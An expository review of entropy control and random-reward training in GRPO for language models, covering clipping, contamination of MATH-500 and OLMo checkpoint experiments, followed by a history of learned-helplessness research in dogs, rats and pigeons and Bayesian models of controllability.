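DAPO raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and keeps the lower one at 0.2. The upper limit mostly blocks updates on unlikely tokens in correct answers. Those updates raise entropy, and a higher limit allows more of them. In Jin and colleagues' runs, this change prevented collapse and even made entropy rise. Loosening the lower limit had the opposite effect, as in the *BAPO* experiment described earlier. Neither change has any effect when each batch gets only one gradient step.

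Cui and colleagues compared the looser limit with two methods based on the covariance law. Clip-Cov removes about 0.02% of tokens from the update, choosing at random among those with high covariance. KL-Cov penalizes changes in the probabilities of the tokens with the highest covariance. The table shows their reported average scores over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
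|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Looser upper clip | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

The looser clip helped early in training, but training then became unstable and accuracy declined. Du and colleagues also saw entropy explode with a clip limit of 0.28. The gains from the covariance methods look reliable for the larger model. For the smaller model they are about two points, and some of the reported averages differ by more than a point from the simple means of the seven scores.

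A later comparison by Yu, Li and Wu was less favourable. At 3 billion parameters, Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy at 27.8%, compared with 24.4% for GRPO and 23.4% for KL-Cov. At 7 billion, KL-Cov was best at 35.7%, compared with 31.7% for GRPO, and Clip-Cov failed completely. With one run per method, these reversals could be chance, but they give no reason to expect either method to be reliably better.

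### Reweighting advantages

Other methods change how much particular tokens or answers count. Jin and colleagues adjusted the weight of tokens with positive advantages, which let them control entropy while keeping performance competitive. Du and colleagues left out mastered tokens only while entropy was below a target, and entropy stayed close to that target in all three of their models. Their complete recipe raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 70.9% to 85.1%, but it also allowed very long answers and used a better checker, so the gain is weak evidence that leaving out mastered tokens improves accuracy.

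*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) gives larger advantages to tokens where the policy is uncertain, and reports better results than with an ordinary entropy bonus. Hao and colleagues found that once entropy was falling, this approach made it fall faster than under plain GRPO. Entropy changes most at uncertain tokens, so giving them extra weight amplifies the current trend. The researchers instead reduce the weight of tokens with a large predicted change in entropy.

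The best weighting may also change during a run. FADE, a method from Decugis and colleagues, adjusts the weights using the policy's recent entropy and success rates. It reached its best pass@1 score 20,000 steps earlier than the best fixed weighting with a 7-billion-parameter model, and 2,000 steps earlier with a 32-billion-parameter model.

These methods can keep a policy varied while rewards still differ, but most of them cannot restart learning once the rewards are all the same. Clip-Cov and the reweighting methods only remove or rescale updates that come from advantages, and when every answer in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero. For this reason, Clip-Cov was inactive in most updates of Yu, Li and Wu's failed run. An entropy bonus still acts on such a group, but the added variety helps only if some of the new answers earn a different reward.

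## Training on random rewards

Unlike a constant reward, coin-flip rewards give GRPO full-sized updates, but these average to zero. If four answers get rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, their advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. The opposite rewards, 0, 1, 0 and 1, are equally likely and would reverse the sign of every advantage.

Suppose the rewards are coin flips and nothing else in training uses the program that checks answers. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that replacing this program with any other would not change the probability of any possible training run. So if accuracy improves, the improvement can't come from information in the rewards about which answers are right.

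Updates that average to zero can still change behaviour on average, because equal changes to a logit don't produce equal changes in probability. Suppose a policy chooses between two answers and gives the rarer one 10% of the time. Raising the rarer answer's logit by 0.46 increases its probability to 15%, while lowering it by the same amount reduces its probability to 6.5%. The average of these is 10.8%, so noise alone makes the rarer answer slightly more common on average. This drift can help or hurt accuracy, depending on the model and the prompts.

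### The original result and a challenge to it

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that coin-flip rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. The effect did not carry over to other model families, and base Llama models got worse. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Reasoning or Memorization?* and also found that random rewards clearly helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but had little effect on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or even harmed it.

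Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) doubt that the gains are real improvements in reasoning. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation*, their post *Heuristics Considered Harmful* attributes the reported gains to heuristics in the algorithm and artifacts of the evaluation. In their own experiments, random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

Unlike the original study, they limited answers to 1,024 tokens, trained on the MATH dataset instead of DeepScaleR, and used half the batch size and one-fifth the learning rate. Random updates move a policy less at a lower learning rate, so these experiments do not refute the original result.

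Independent work by Wu and colleagues supports the complaint about evaluation. They found that Qwen's base models score much lower on MATH-500 when the official chat template surrounds each question. A base model has never seen that template, so its measured starting accuracy is probably too low. In their replication, much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain only brought it back to the accuracy it had without the template before training. Some of the 21.4-point gain may therefore come from the model overcoming an unsuitable prompt.

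### Clipping that favours likely tokens

Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping turns the noise from random rewards into a consistent push. Clipping limits the change in a token's probability in proportion to its starting value, so likely tokens have more room to rise than unlikely ones. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token that starts above 83% can never reach the upper limit, so clipping can block a decrease in its probability but never an increase. Clipping could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math might be sound mathematical reasoning.

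*Exploration vs Exploitation* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B repeatedly on coin-flip rewards, with and without clipping. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Tightening the clipping limit to 0.15 or 0.1 made little difference, and the runs that succeeded still reached about 70% on MATH-500.

The paper also calculates that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the unclipped part averages zero and so accumulates much more slowly than a consistent bias would. If the whole correction pointed in one direction, its accumulated effect could match that of the unclipped part after about 300 updates.

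Mao and colleagues provide stronger evidence from an early set of 55 runs in which clipping never took effect. Five of the 15 runs that used random rewards and groups of four still gained more than ten points. Random rewards can therefore raise accuracy without clipping, though clipping may make training more or less stable.

### How clipping lowers entropy

Under random rewards, the covariance law predicts no first-order change in entropy. For an unclipped update with answers of a single token, the second-order term from *Exploration vs Exploitation* gives:

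average change in entropy ≈ −η² · (1 − 2^(1−G))/(2G) · Φ

Here η is the step size, G the group size and Φ a number that depends on how uneven the policy is. With two possible answers, the likelier of which has probability p,

Φ = 1 − (2p − 1) · log(p/(1 − p))

This equals 1 for an even split and falls to zero at p = 0.824. Random rewards therefore lower the entropy of a fairly even policy and raise the entropy of a strongly peaked one. The paper estimated Φ for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64 answers to each of 500 training questions. The estimate was negative for 358 of the questions, so entropy should tend to rise without clipping.

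Clipping can reverse this. Take the policy that gives its rarer answer 10% of the time, and suppose clipping stops each update exactly at its limits of 0.8 and 1.2 times the old probability.

| | Rare answer after a push up | Rare answer after a push down | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | – | – | 0.325 |
| Without clipping | 15% | 6.5% | 0.332 |
| With clipping | 12% | 8% | 0.323 |

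Without clipping, the rare answer gains 5 points or loses 3.5. Clipping limits both changes to 2 points, so it shrinks the increase more than the decrease. A 2-point loss lowers entropy more than a 2-point gain raises it, so entropy falls on average.

Consistent with this account, entropy fell steadily in the clipped runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and rose in the unclipped ones. But accuracy improved in both kinds of run, so lower entropy can't be the cause of the gains.

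Lower entropy does not guarantee higher accuracy. In the paper's training runs on past problems from AIME, a much harder competition, clipping still lowered the same model's entropy, but its accuracy fluctuated with little improvement. On hard problems a model's most likely answers are less often right, so concentrating probability on them helps less. In unclipped runs on the AIME problems, entropy rose, and accuracy improved in some runs and fell in others.

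Clipping did matter for stability. Without it, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps. But around step 150 its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply.

### Memorized test problems

If a model has already seen the test problems and their answers, random updates might only make it more likely to recall them. To check for this contamination, Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and let them continue. The table shows how often each model reproduced the missing text exactly, and how often its continuation contained the right answer to the full problem.

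| Model | Test | Missing text reproduced | Right answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B could also complete 42% of the AMC problems and 20% of the AIME 2024 problems, but none from AIME 2025. Its training data evidently included many of the older problems.

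For a comparison free of contamination, Wu and colleagues built RandomCalculation, a program that generates arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operations. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these expressions with true rewards steadily improved its accuracy. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly destroyed the model's ability. They conclude that contamination, rather than strong mathematical ability, explains the original result.

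Their audit leaves little doubt that MATH-500 is a poor test for Qwen. The second half of the conclusion is less secure, because RandomCalculation is not just newer than MATH-500 but also a different kind of test. It has no word problems, and its answers are often long decimals such as 8586.00036544592, so a model that is good at competition mathematics may not be good at RandomCalculation.

Other results suggest that contamination is neither sufficient nor necessary for these gains. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may have seen the same problems, did not make similar gains when trained on random rewards in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. R1-Distill-Llama-8B did improve, but it is not a clean counterexample because, according to the paper, the models it was derived from also show contamination on MATH-500. Mao and colleagues found large gains in some runs on newly generated word problems, whose answers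 a model could not have memorized. Their models had seen similar exercises in training, so familiarity with the method may still have helped.

### Fewer harmful rewards in stronger models

*Exploration vs Exploitation* proposes that strong models benefit because they give fewer wrong answers for a coin flip to reward. Suppose n of the G answers in a group are right. With true rewards of 1 and 0, and before division by the standard deviation, the right answers have advantages that add up to n(G − n)/G. The paper calls any shortfall from this total the damage. Under coin-flip rewards,

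average damage = n(G − n)/G

variance of the damage = n(G − n)/(4G)

When 8 of 16 answers are right, the damage averages 4 with a standard deviation of 1, and when 14 are right, it averages 1.75 with a standard deviation of 0.66. This fits the observation that accuracy oscillated more in models that started near 50% than in those that started near 70%.

But the formulas are symmetrical, so the average damage is the same for a model that gets 2 of 16 answers right as for one that gets 14 right. The paper's argument therefore depends on how the damage arises. It proves that when most answers are right, the damage comes more often from right answers that miss a reward than from wrong answers that receive one.

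A more basic problem is that the account can explain why training is steadier in strong models, but not why their accuracy should rise. The average damage from random rewards equals the whole benefit of true rewards, so the right answers' advantages add up to zero on average, however strong the model is.

In the experiments, stronger models tended to improve more. R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. On the AIME problems, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B made steady early gains and Qwen2.5-Math-7B made almost none. These models also differ in size, training data and answer length, so strength may not be the cause.

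### Abilities the model already has

Mao and colleagues suggest that random updates help when a model already has an ability it rarely uses. They studied this in OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during its original training. That training began with a long stage on general text, followed by a shorter mid-training stage on selected material, including mathematics exercises.

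They trained each of 37 checkpoints with GRPO for 500 steps on generated arithmetic word problems, sampling four answers per problem. They used four seeds with true rewards and eight with random ones. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the sampled answers and the coin flips. The table shows accuracy on 200 other problems for six of the checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Before | True rewards, mean | Random rewards, mean | Random rewards, best seed |
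|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 3,896 billion tokens, end of first stage | 2.5% | 82.0% | 6.8% | 13.0% |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | 99.4% | 40.3% | 77.5% |
| 13 billion into mid-training | 19.0% | 99.4% | 7.3% | 20.0% |
| 21 billion into mid-training | 26.0% | 99.5% | 39.3% | 89.5% |
| 50 billion into mid-training | 20.5% | 99.4% | 13.8% | 23.5% |

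The paper describes three stages: at first neither true nor random rewards help, then only true rewards do, and during mid-training random rewards can help as well. A checkpoint's current accuracy is not enough to tell how much it will gain. Two early checkpoints both scored 3.5% before reinforcement learning, but training on true rewards raised one to an average of 5% and the other to 31%.

Gains in the third stage were much smaller on average than in the best runs. Across all 96 random-reward runs that started from mid-training checkpoints, mean accuracy rose from 18.5% to 22.2%, and more than half the runs ended below their starting point. The best seed at each checkpoint averaged 56%. The mean gain exceeded ten percentage points at only three of the 12 mid-training checkpoints.

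Picking the best seed also reintroduces information from the answer checker. Mao and colleagues calculate that choosing one run out of eight adds at most three bits of information about correctness, but note that a single bit can distinguish a perfect run from a poor one. The best score shows that training on noise can produce high accuracy, but the expected result is the mean across seeds.

The loss in these runs also included a small, nonrandom term based on the reference model, with a coefficient of 0.01. As implemented, it slightly lowers the probability of every sampled token, like a constant reward of −0.01. Since the sampler excluded the least likely tokens, the sign law described earlier implies that this term flattens the policy on average. The runs with true rewards did not include this term.

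### The same answers and coin flips for two checkpoints

A second experiment removed that term and also tested whether the quality of a model's own answers explains its gains. Mao and colleagues took the checkpoint from the end of the first stage and the one 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each checkpoint generated a set of answers, and both were then trained separately on each set. For a given set, both checkpoints received the same answers and the same coin flips, so the same wrong answers earned rewards. They ran each combination of checkpoint and answer set 16 times.

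| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Before | Mean gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of first stage | End of first stage | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| End of first stage | Mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of first stage | 2.5% | +2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 points | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more on average from both sets, although the number of accidentally rewarded wrong answers was the same, so something about the model being trained must affect the outcome. The source of the answers seems to matter too, as both checkpoints gained more from the mid-training checkpoint's answers. These results don't contradict the calculation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, which concerns models that learn from their own answers, but they show that the number of harmful rewards doesn't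 fully explain the gains.

With 16 runs per combination, the averages are uncertain. The 95% interval for the difference in mean gain runs from −5 to +15 points for answers from the end of the first stage, and from +3 to +19 for the mid-training answers. Only one of six tests planned in advance was significant after correction for multiple testing. It showed that when both checkpoints trained on the first-stage answers, the mid-training checkpoint changed more in either direction.

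The scoring method also affected the results. The earlier checkpoint often answered the question and then made up another one, and the scorer could take a number from the second. When Mao and colleagues cut each text off before the next question, the earlier checkpoint's starting accuracy was 41.5% instead of 2.5%, while the mid-training checkpoint's was 14.5%. By this measure, random rewards lowered the earlier checkpoint's mean accuracy to 29% or 21%, depending on the source of the answers, and raised the mid-training checkpoint's to 38% or 39%. The two checkpoints still responded differently, but the earlier one started out more accurate and changed more during training than the original scores had suggested.

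The way the models wrote their answers also changed. Before random-reward training, 93.5% of the mid-training checkpoint's outputs used a recognized marker for the final answer, but afterward only about half did. In the larger set of runs, 15 with random rewards ended at 50% accuracy or more, but 11 of those scored zero under a stricter scorer that required the requested answer line. Some runs may have improved because the model stopped stating an answer in the requested form and wrote out a short calculation instead. That would fit the idea that the model already had an ability it wasn't using, but Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the change could be superficial and do not identify the internal property responsible.

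### Prompts made of random tokens

If random rewards bring out an existing ability, the training prompts may affect the result even when they contain no problem to solve. Mao and colleagues tested this on the last mid-training checkpoint, which scored 20.5% before this further training. One set of prompts kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, but replaced the question with random tokens. Another consisted entirely of random tokens. For comparison, they also trained on the original word problems, the same problems with their words shuffled, and unrelated questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. All the runs used coin-flip rewards, and all the resulting models were tested on real word problems.

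| Training prompts | Runs | Mean final accuracy | Best seed | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and original problem | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Instruction and shuffled problem | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Instruction and unrelated question | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Instruction and random tokens | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

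Adding the instruction to the random tokens raised the best score from 23.0% to 68.5% but lowered the mean from 20.4% to 17.5%. The clearest effect was that accuracy changed by an average of 12.6 points with the instruction and only 1.1 without it, a difference far too large to be chance. There were also four large gains with the instruction and none without it, but that difference could still be chance.

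The adjustable weights of the model trained on random tokens alone moved about as far from their starting values as in the runs with the instruction. Its answers to mathematics problems hardly changed, presumably because updates to what it writes after gibberish have little effect on what it writes after a mathematics instruction. The rules for choosing the random tokens also differed slightly between the two sets of prompts, so the instruction may not account for the entire difference.

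Final scores also varied more with the instruction in two other base models. With it, Qwen2.5-7B's scores ranged from 0% to 91.5%, with a mean of 50.8%, up from about 44%. Without it, they stayed between 43% and 51%. Llama-3.1-8B's best run with the instruction reached 64%, but its mean fell from 25.5% to 16.6%. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), whose work Mao and colleagues review, found that the topic of ordinary prompts also matters. Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when the prompts were mathematics problems. When the prompts were general conversations, random rewards hardly changed the model's accuracy on MATH and lowered it on AMC.

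Gains from random rewards are also easy to lose. One run on unrelated questions reached 86.0% at step 300 and ended at 22.5%. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues gave a mid-training checkpoint true rewards for 50 steps and random ones for the next 450. Three of the five runs ended with large gains. The other two had reached 78.5% and 90.5% by step 100, but further training on random rewards reduced them to 1.0% and 3.0%.

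## Learned helplessness in animals

Psychologists were studying outcomes that do not depend on the subject's actions decades before anyone trained a language model on coin flips. *Learned helplessness* is their term for an animal's failure to escape avoidable shocks after exposure to inescapable ones.

Learned helplessness was discovered by accident when two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania, Russell Leaf and Bruce Overmier, gave dogs 64 pairings of a tone with a shock. Most of the dogs then failed to learn to escape shock in a different apparatus. Overmier and Seligman (1967), in *Effects of Inescapable Shock upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, left out the tone and varied the number, length and spacing of the shocks. Dogs still failed when tested 24 hours later, but not when tested 48 hours later.

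### The 1967 experiments with three groups

Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, tested whether control over the shocks made the difference, using three groups of eight dogs. The escape dogs hung in a harness and received 64 shocks to the hind feet, about 90 seconds apart. They could end a shock by pressing a panel beside the head; otherwise it stopped after 30 seconds. The yoked dogs received 64 shocks in the same harness, but their panels did nothing. Each shock lasted as long as the escape dogs had taken, on average, to end the corresponding one. The unshocked dogs had no harness session.

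A day later, every dog had ten trials in a shuttle box, two compartments separated by a shoulder-high barrier. In each trial, the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. Jumping the barrier ended the shock, or prevented it if the dog jumped before it started. If the dog did not jump, the trial ended 60 seconds after the lights dimmed.

| Group | Dogs that failed at least 9 of 10 trials | Average failures in 10 trials | Average time to jump |
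|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | 0 of 8 | 2.63 | 27.0 s |
| Unshocked | 1 of 8 | 2.25 | 25.9 s |
| Yoked | 6 of 8 | 7.25 | 48.2 s |

A week later, five of the six yoked dogs that had failed still did not escape on a single trial.

The groups are small, but later work found similar rates. Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, counted about 150 dogs that received inescapable shock between 1965 and 1969. Two-thirds never learned to escape, and the other third behaved normally. Among several hundred dogs without earlier shocks, about 5% failed to learn this.

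In the 1967 experiment, Seligman and Maier excluded two dogs from the escape group because the dogs never learned to press the panel. They applied no such filter to the yoked dogs, which could have biased the comparison. One of the two excluded dogs later escaped normally in the shuttle box, but it was tested after 48 hours, when the effect might have worn off anyway. Even if both dogs counted as failures, the escape group's failure rate would be 20%, compared with 75% for the yoked dogs.

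In a second experiment, with nine dogs per group, one group escaped shock in the shuttle box before receiving inescapable shocks in the harness. When these dogs returned to the box, they escaped normally. Seligman and Maier later called this protection *immunization*. These dogs also pressed the useless panels more often than dogs without the earlier experience. Another nine dogs received shocks in the shuttle box that they could not end. They gained no protection, so familiarity with the box was not enough.

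### What yoking isolates, and Church's objection

Since the escape and yoked dogs received the same amount of shock on average, shock alone cannot explain why only the yoked dogs failed. The groups differed in whether pressing a panel had any effect. Researchers have since used this comparison in experiments on language models.

The psychologist Russell Church had already criticized yoked designs in a 1964 article, *Systematic Effect of Random Error in the Yoked Control Design*. He argued that random differences between subjects can produce a consistent difference between the groups even if control itself has no effect.

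Suppose half the dogs are twice as sensitive to shock as the others. The sensitive dogs end each shock after 2 seconds and the others after 4. If the harm from a shock is its duration times the dog's sensitivity, every escape dog suffers 4 units (2 × 2 or 4 × 1). The yoked dogs all get the average duration, 3 seconds, so the sensitive ones suffer 6 units and the others 3, an average of 4.5. The yoked group is worse off although the average shock is equally long. In general,

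average harm = average duration × average sensitivity + covariance of the two

The covariance between sensitivity and shock duration is zero for the yoked dogs but negative for the escape dogs, because the sensitive ones cut their shocks short. Pairing each yoked animal with one escape animal, as later experiments with rats do, gives the same average, since a sensitive animal may get an insensitive partner.

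Maier and Seligman dismissed the objection in a footnote, arguing that it does not apply to helplessness research because the yoked group there is the experimental group and the other two are the controls. This doesn't answer the objection, because the bias affects the difference between the groups whichever ones are called controls. Changing the design is a better response. In *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning*, eight mice pressed one lever that gave food and, on every eighth press, a shock. The experimenters then replayed each mouse's own shock times while it pressed a second lever. Comparing each mouse with itself removes differences between animals, though a mouse's sensitivity can still change from moment to moment.

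### The original theory

Maier and Seligman define an outcome as uncontrollable if, for every action the animal takes,

p(outcome | action) = p(outcome | no such action)

Constant and random rewards both fit this definition.

The theory explains the yoked dogs' behaviour in five steps:

1. The dog struggles at first, but the shocks end at times unrelated to anything it does.
2. It learns that the end of a shock is independent of its actions.
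3. It expects the same of future shocks, including those in a new place.
4. Animals try to escape partly because they expect trying to bring relief, so the dog tries less.
5. If it does escape, the same expectation makes it slower to learn that its action worked.

The second step was controversial because behaviourists of the time believed that animals learn from pairings of a response with an outcome. To detect independence, an animal must also track how often the shock ends when it does not respond.

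The fifth step explains why about a third of the dogs with earlier inescapable shocks escaped once after a few trials and then went back to taking the shock. An untreated dog that escapes once usually keeps escaping. Students who had heard inescapable noise showed a milder version of this effect. They solved anagrams whose letters were always scrambled in the same order, and needed an average of 6.9 consecutive successes before they saw the pattern, compared with 4.5 after escapable noise and 3.7 after none.

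In 1968, Seligman, Maier and Geer tested a remedy on three chronically helpless dogs. They used leashes to drag the dogs across the shuttle box, and crossing ended the shock. The dogs began to cross by themselves after 20, 35 and 50 pulls respectively, and they went on escaping. This fits the theory well, because the dogs needed to learn that crossing worked and would not cross on their own to find out.

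The theory also says that helplessness depends on the expected contingency between actions and outcomes, not the real one. Glass and Singer played loud noise to students and gave some of them a button that they believed would stop it, but asked them not to press it. None of them pressed it, yet they later performed as well as students who had controlled the noise.

### Learned inactivity and neurochemical depletion

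Some critics proposed that the animals had learned to move, or to stay still, in ways that interfered with escape. Anisman and Waller argued in 1973 that inescapable shock makes freezing the dominant response. Bracewell and Black suggested in 1974 that struggling makes a shock hurt more, which teaches the animal to hold still.

Several experiments count against these accounts. Overmier and Seligman gave dogs inescapable shocks while the drug curare paralysed them, so that movement could not make the shocks worse. The dogs still failed to escape shocks later. Maier trained dogs to end shocks by keeping almost perfectly still. If inactivity were the problem, these dogs should have done at least as badly as yoked ones. They were slow to start jumping, but all of them learned to, while half the yoked dogs never did in 12 days of testing.

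The most precise test, by Maier and Testa, used rats. Rats run across a shuttle box almost by reflex, so those given inescapable shocks earlier still learn to escape when one crossing ends the shock, but they fail when it takes two. When the shock paused for one second after the first of the two crossings, they learned as well as rats with no earlier shocks. When a single crossing ended the shock only after a one-second delay, they learned very slowly, while the delay did not affect rats with no earlier shocks. The break and the delay changed how easily the rats could tell that their movements worked, but not which movements they had to make.

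Jay Weiss and colleagues proposed that animals fail to escape because severe stress depletes norepinephrine, a signalling chemical that the brain needs for movement. In their experiments, rats that swam for 3.5 minutes in water at 2 °C failed to escape shock half an hour later, while rats that swam in warm water escaped. The cold-water rats could still escape if they only had to poke their noses through a hole.

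Maier and Seligman accepted that cold water impairs movement but denied that this was learned helplessness. The effect of cold water was gone after 24 hours, when researchers usually test for helplessness. Most of the depletion studies used at least 20 hours of strong shock, compared with about an hour of much weaker shock in the helplessness studies with rats. Depletion also fades with repeated stress, yet rats still failed escape tests after 15 daily sessions of inescapable shock.

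Another of their arguments has held up less well. In the 1976 review, they cited rats that still failed to escape a week after a single session, which they considered too long for a temporary chemical change to explain. Maier, Coon and colleagues (1979) found in *The Time Course of Learned Helplessness, Inactivity, and Nociceptive Deficits in Rats* that escape failures and a general reduction in activity both disappeared within 48 hours, which suggests that a temporary bodily state contributed to the failures.

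### The reversal of 2016

In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), Maier and Seligman reversed their theory's central claim. They now hold that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged aversive events, and that animals learn that they have control. The 1967 results fit both versions. In the original theory, lack of control harmed the yoked dogs, while in the new one, shock harms all dogs unless they detect that they can end it.

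*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) uses evidence from rats to describe a brain circuit with two main parts. The dorsal raphe nucleus, a cluster of about 30,000 neurons in the brainstem, releases serotonin into areas that increase fear and inhibit escape. Shock excites it through several pathways, which are equally active whether or not the rat can end the shock. The medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, responds when the rat's own action ends the shock, and then inhibits the dorsal raphe.

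In these experiments, a rat could end shocks to its tail by turning a wheel, while its yoked partner received identical shocks. The researchers then silenced or activated parts of the circuit:

| Intervention | Could the rat end the shocks? | Later escape |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Normal |
| None | No | Impaired |
| Prefrontal cortex silenced | Yes | Impaired |
| Prefrontal cortex activated | No | Normal |
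| Dorsal raphe inhibited | No | Normal |
| Dorsal raphe activated | No shocks given | Impaired |

According to *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression*, the silencing experiment used the drug muscimol to silence the prefrontal cortex and measured serotonin in the dorsal raphe. Rats with a silenced prefrontal cortex turned the wheel as efficiently as other rats, so they had the same control over their shocks, but they became as impaired as yoked rats. Silencing did not impair rats that received no shocks.

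These results also weaken Church's objection. Both groups of rats, with and without a working prefrontal cortex, ended their own shocks, so the relation between sensitivity and shock duration should have been the same in each. In the activation experiment, neither group could end its shocks.

The benefit of control also depends on how the rat learns to turn the wheel. Brains have a *goal-directed* system, which tracks whether an action changes the probability of an outcome, and a *habit* system, which links a situation to a response without representing the outcome. Blocking learning in the goal-directed part of the striatum removed the benefit of control, but blocking it in the habit part did not. The rats turned the wheel normally in both cases.

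The circuit also explains immunization. A session with control changes the prefrontal cortex so that it also responds to later shocks that the rat cannot end. Rats that had control at 35 days old were still protected 56 days later. If a drug stopped the prefrontal cortex from making new proteins after the session, the rats kept the immediate benefit but did not become immune. Activating the prefrontal cortex without any shock did not immunize rats either.

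The revised account also explains why the effects usually fade. Intense serotonin release makes certain receptors in the dorsal raphe nucleus less sensitive, which leaves the nucleus overreactive for a few days. If the rat had just learned that it had no control, it would have no obvious reason to recover so soon.

### Difficulties for the revised account

The original dogs do not completely fit that timetable. After several sessions of inescapable shock, they still failed to escape shock a week later, when a receptor change lasting a few days should have worn off. Either repeated sessions affect the brain for longer, or some learning also contributes.

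Most of the circuit work used male rats. Female rats learn to turn the wheel just as well, but control does not protect them from helplessness. Baratta and colleagues found that females relied on the habit system during the task. Blocking one type of dopamine receptor in the prefrontal cortex shifted them to the goal-directed system, and control then protected them. This result supports the proposed circuit, but it means that being able to end the shock does not by itself prevent helplessness.

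*Metaplasticity and behavior* reviews a similar effect in rats whose spinal cords had been surgically cut off from the brain. Rats that could end shocks to a leg by lifting it later learned faster than unshocked rats. Yoked rats failed to learn, even though they responded often and the experimenters had adjusted the shocks to affect every rat's leg equally strongly. Neither the dorsal raphe nor the prefrontal cortex can be involved. The spinal effect may be a separate phenomenon, but it shows that a nervous system can be sensitive to control without the circuit in the revised theory.

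*Is Learned Helplessness Learned* (2021) challenges the reversal more directly. It argues that laboratory rats have probably never learned to expect control, so the experiments cannot show what happens when an animal loses that expectation. It proposes giving animals long periods of escapable shock, then long periods of inescapable shock. The immunization experiments already used that order, and the escapable shock protected the animals, but a much longer loss of control might eventually overcome that protection.

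### Rewards that do not depend on behaviour

Of the animal experiments, those with uncontrollable rewards most closely resemble training with uninformative rewards. The original theory of learned helplessness covered outcomes of any kind, so it predicted that food given regardless of what the animal does would also interfere with later learning. The revised theory explains passivity as a response to aversive events, so it gives no reason to expect free food to have this effect.

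Engberg and colleagues tested pigeons in 1973. One group pressed a treadle for food, a second got food whatever it did, and a third had only brief practice with the feeder. The experimenters then lit a key shortly before each delivery of food, which normally leads pigeons to peck the key. The treadle group began pecking soonest and the free-food group last.

Critics pointed out that the food in this test came whether or not the birds pecked, so pecking was mostly a reflex and not a learned way of getting food. The free-food birds might also have learned to stand by the feeder, which would keep them away from the key. Welker therefore ran an experiment in 1974 in which pigeons had to press a treadle to get food. The birds that had previously received free food again learned more slowly, and the difference was larger when each delivery took three presses. Waiting by the feeder could still explain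 part of the difference.

Unsolvable discrimination problems resemble coin-flip rewards even more closely, because neither choice is more likely to be correct and the feedback therefore contains no information about what to do. Bainbridge found that rats given such a problem did very poorly 20 days later on a solvable one and in a maze. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) gave unsolvable problems to students, who afterwards failed more often to escape a loud noise and to solve anagrams.

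For people, though, repeated failure is itself unpleasant, so the student experiments don't separate the effects of lacking control from those of an aversive experience. The pigeons are a cleaner case because nothing bad happened to them. They learned more slowly but didn't become totally passive, as the dogs did. This fits the idea that animals can learn that their actions don't matter, but the dogs' passivity may also have required something aversive.

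### Learners that estimate controllability

Huys and Dayan (2009), in *A Bayesian Formulation of Behavioral Control*, formalised control as a prior belief about which outcomes an agent's actions can bring about in a new environment. If earlier environments offered little control, sound inference can then produce behaviour that looks maladaptive. Lieder, Goodman and Huys (2013), in *Learned Helplessness and Generalization*, added learning at several levels, from particular actions up to environments in general, and showed that this is enough to reproduce both the failure to escape and the slower reward learning seen after inescapable shock.

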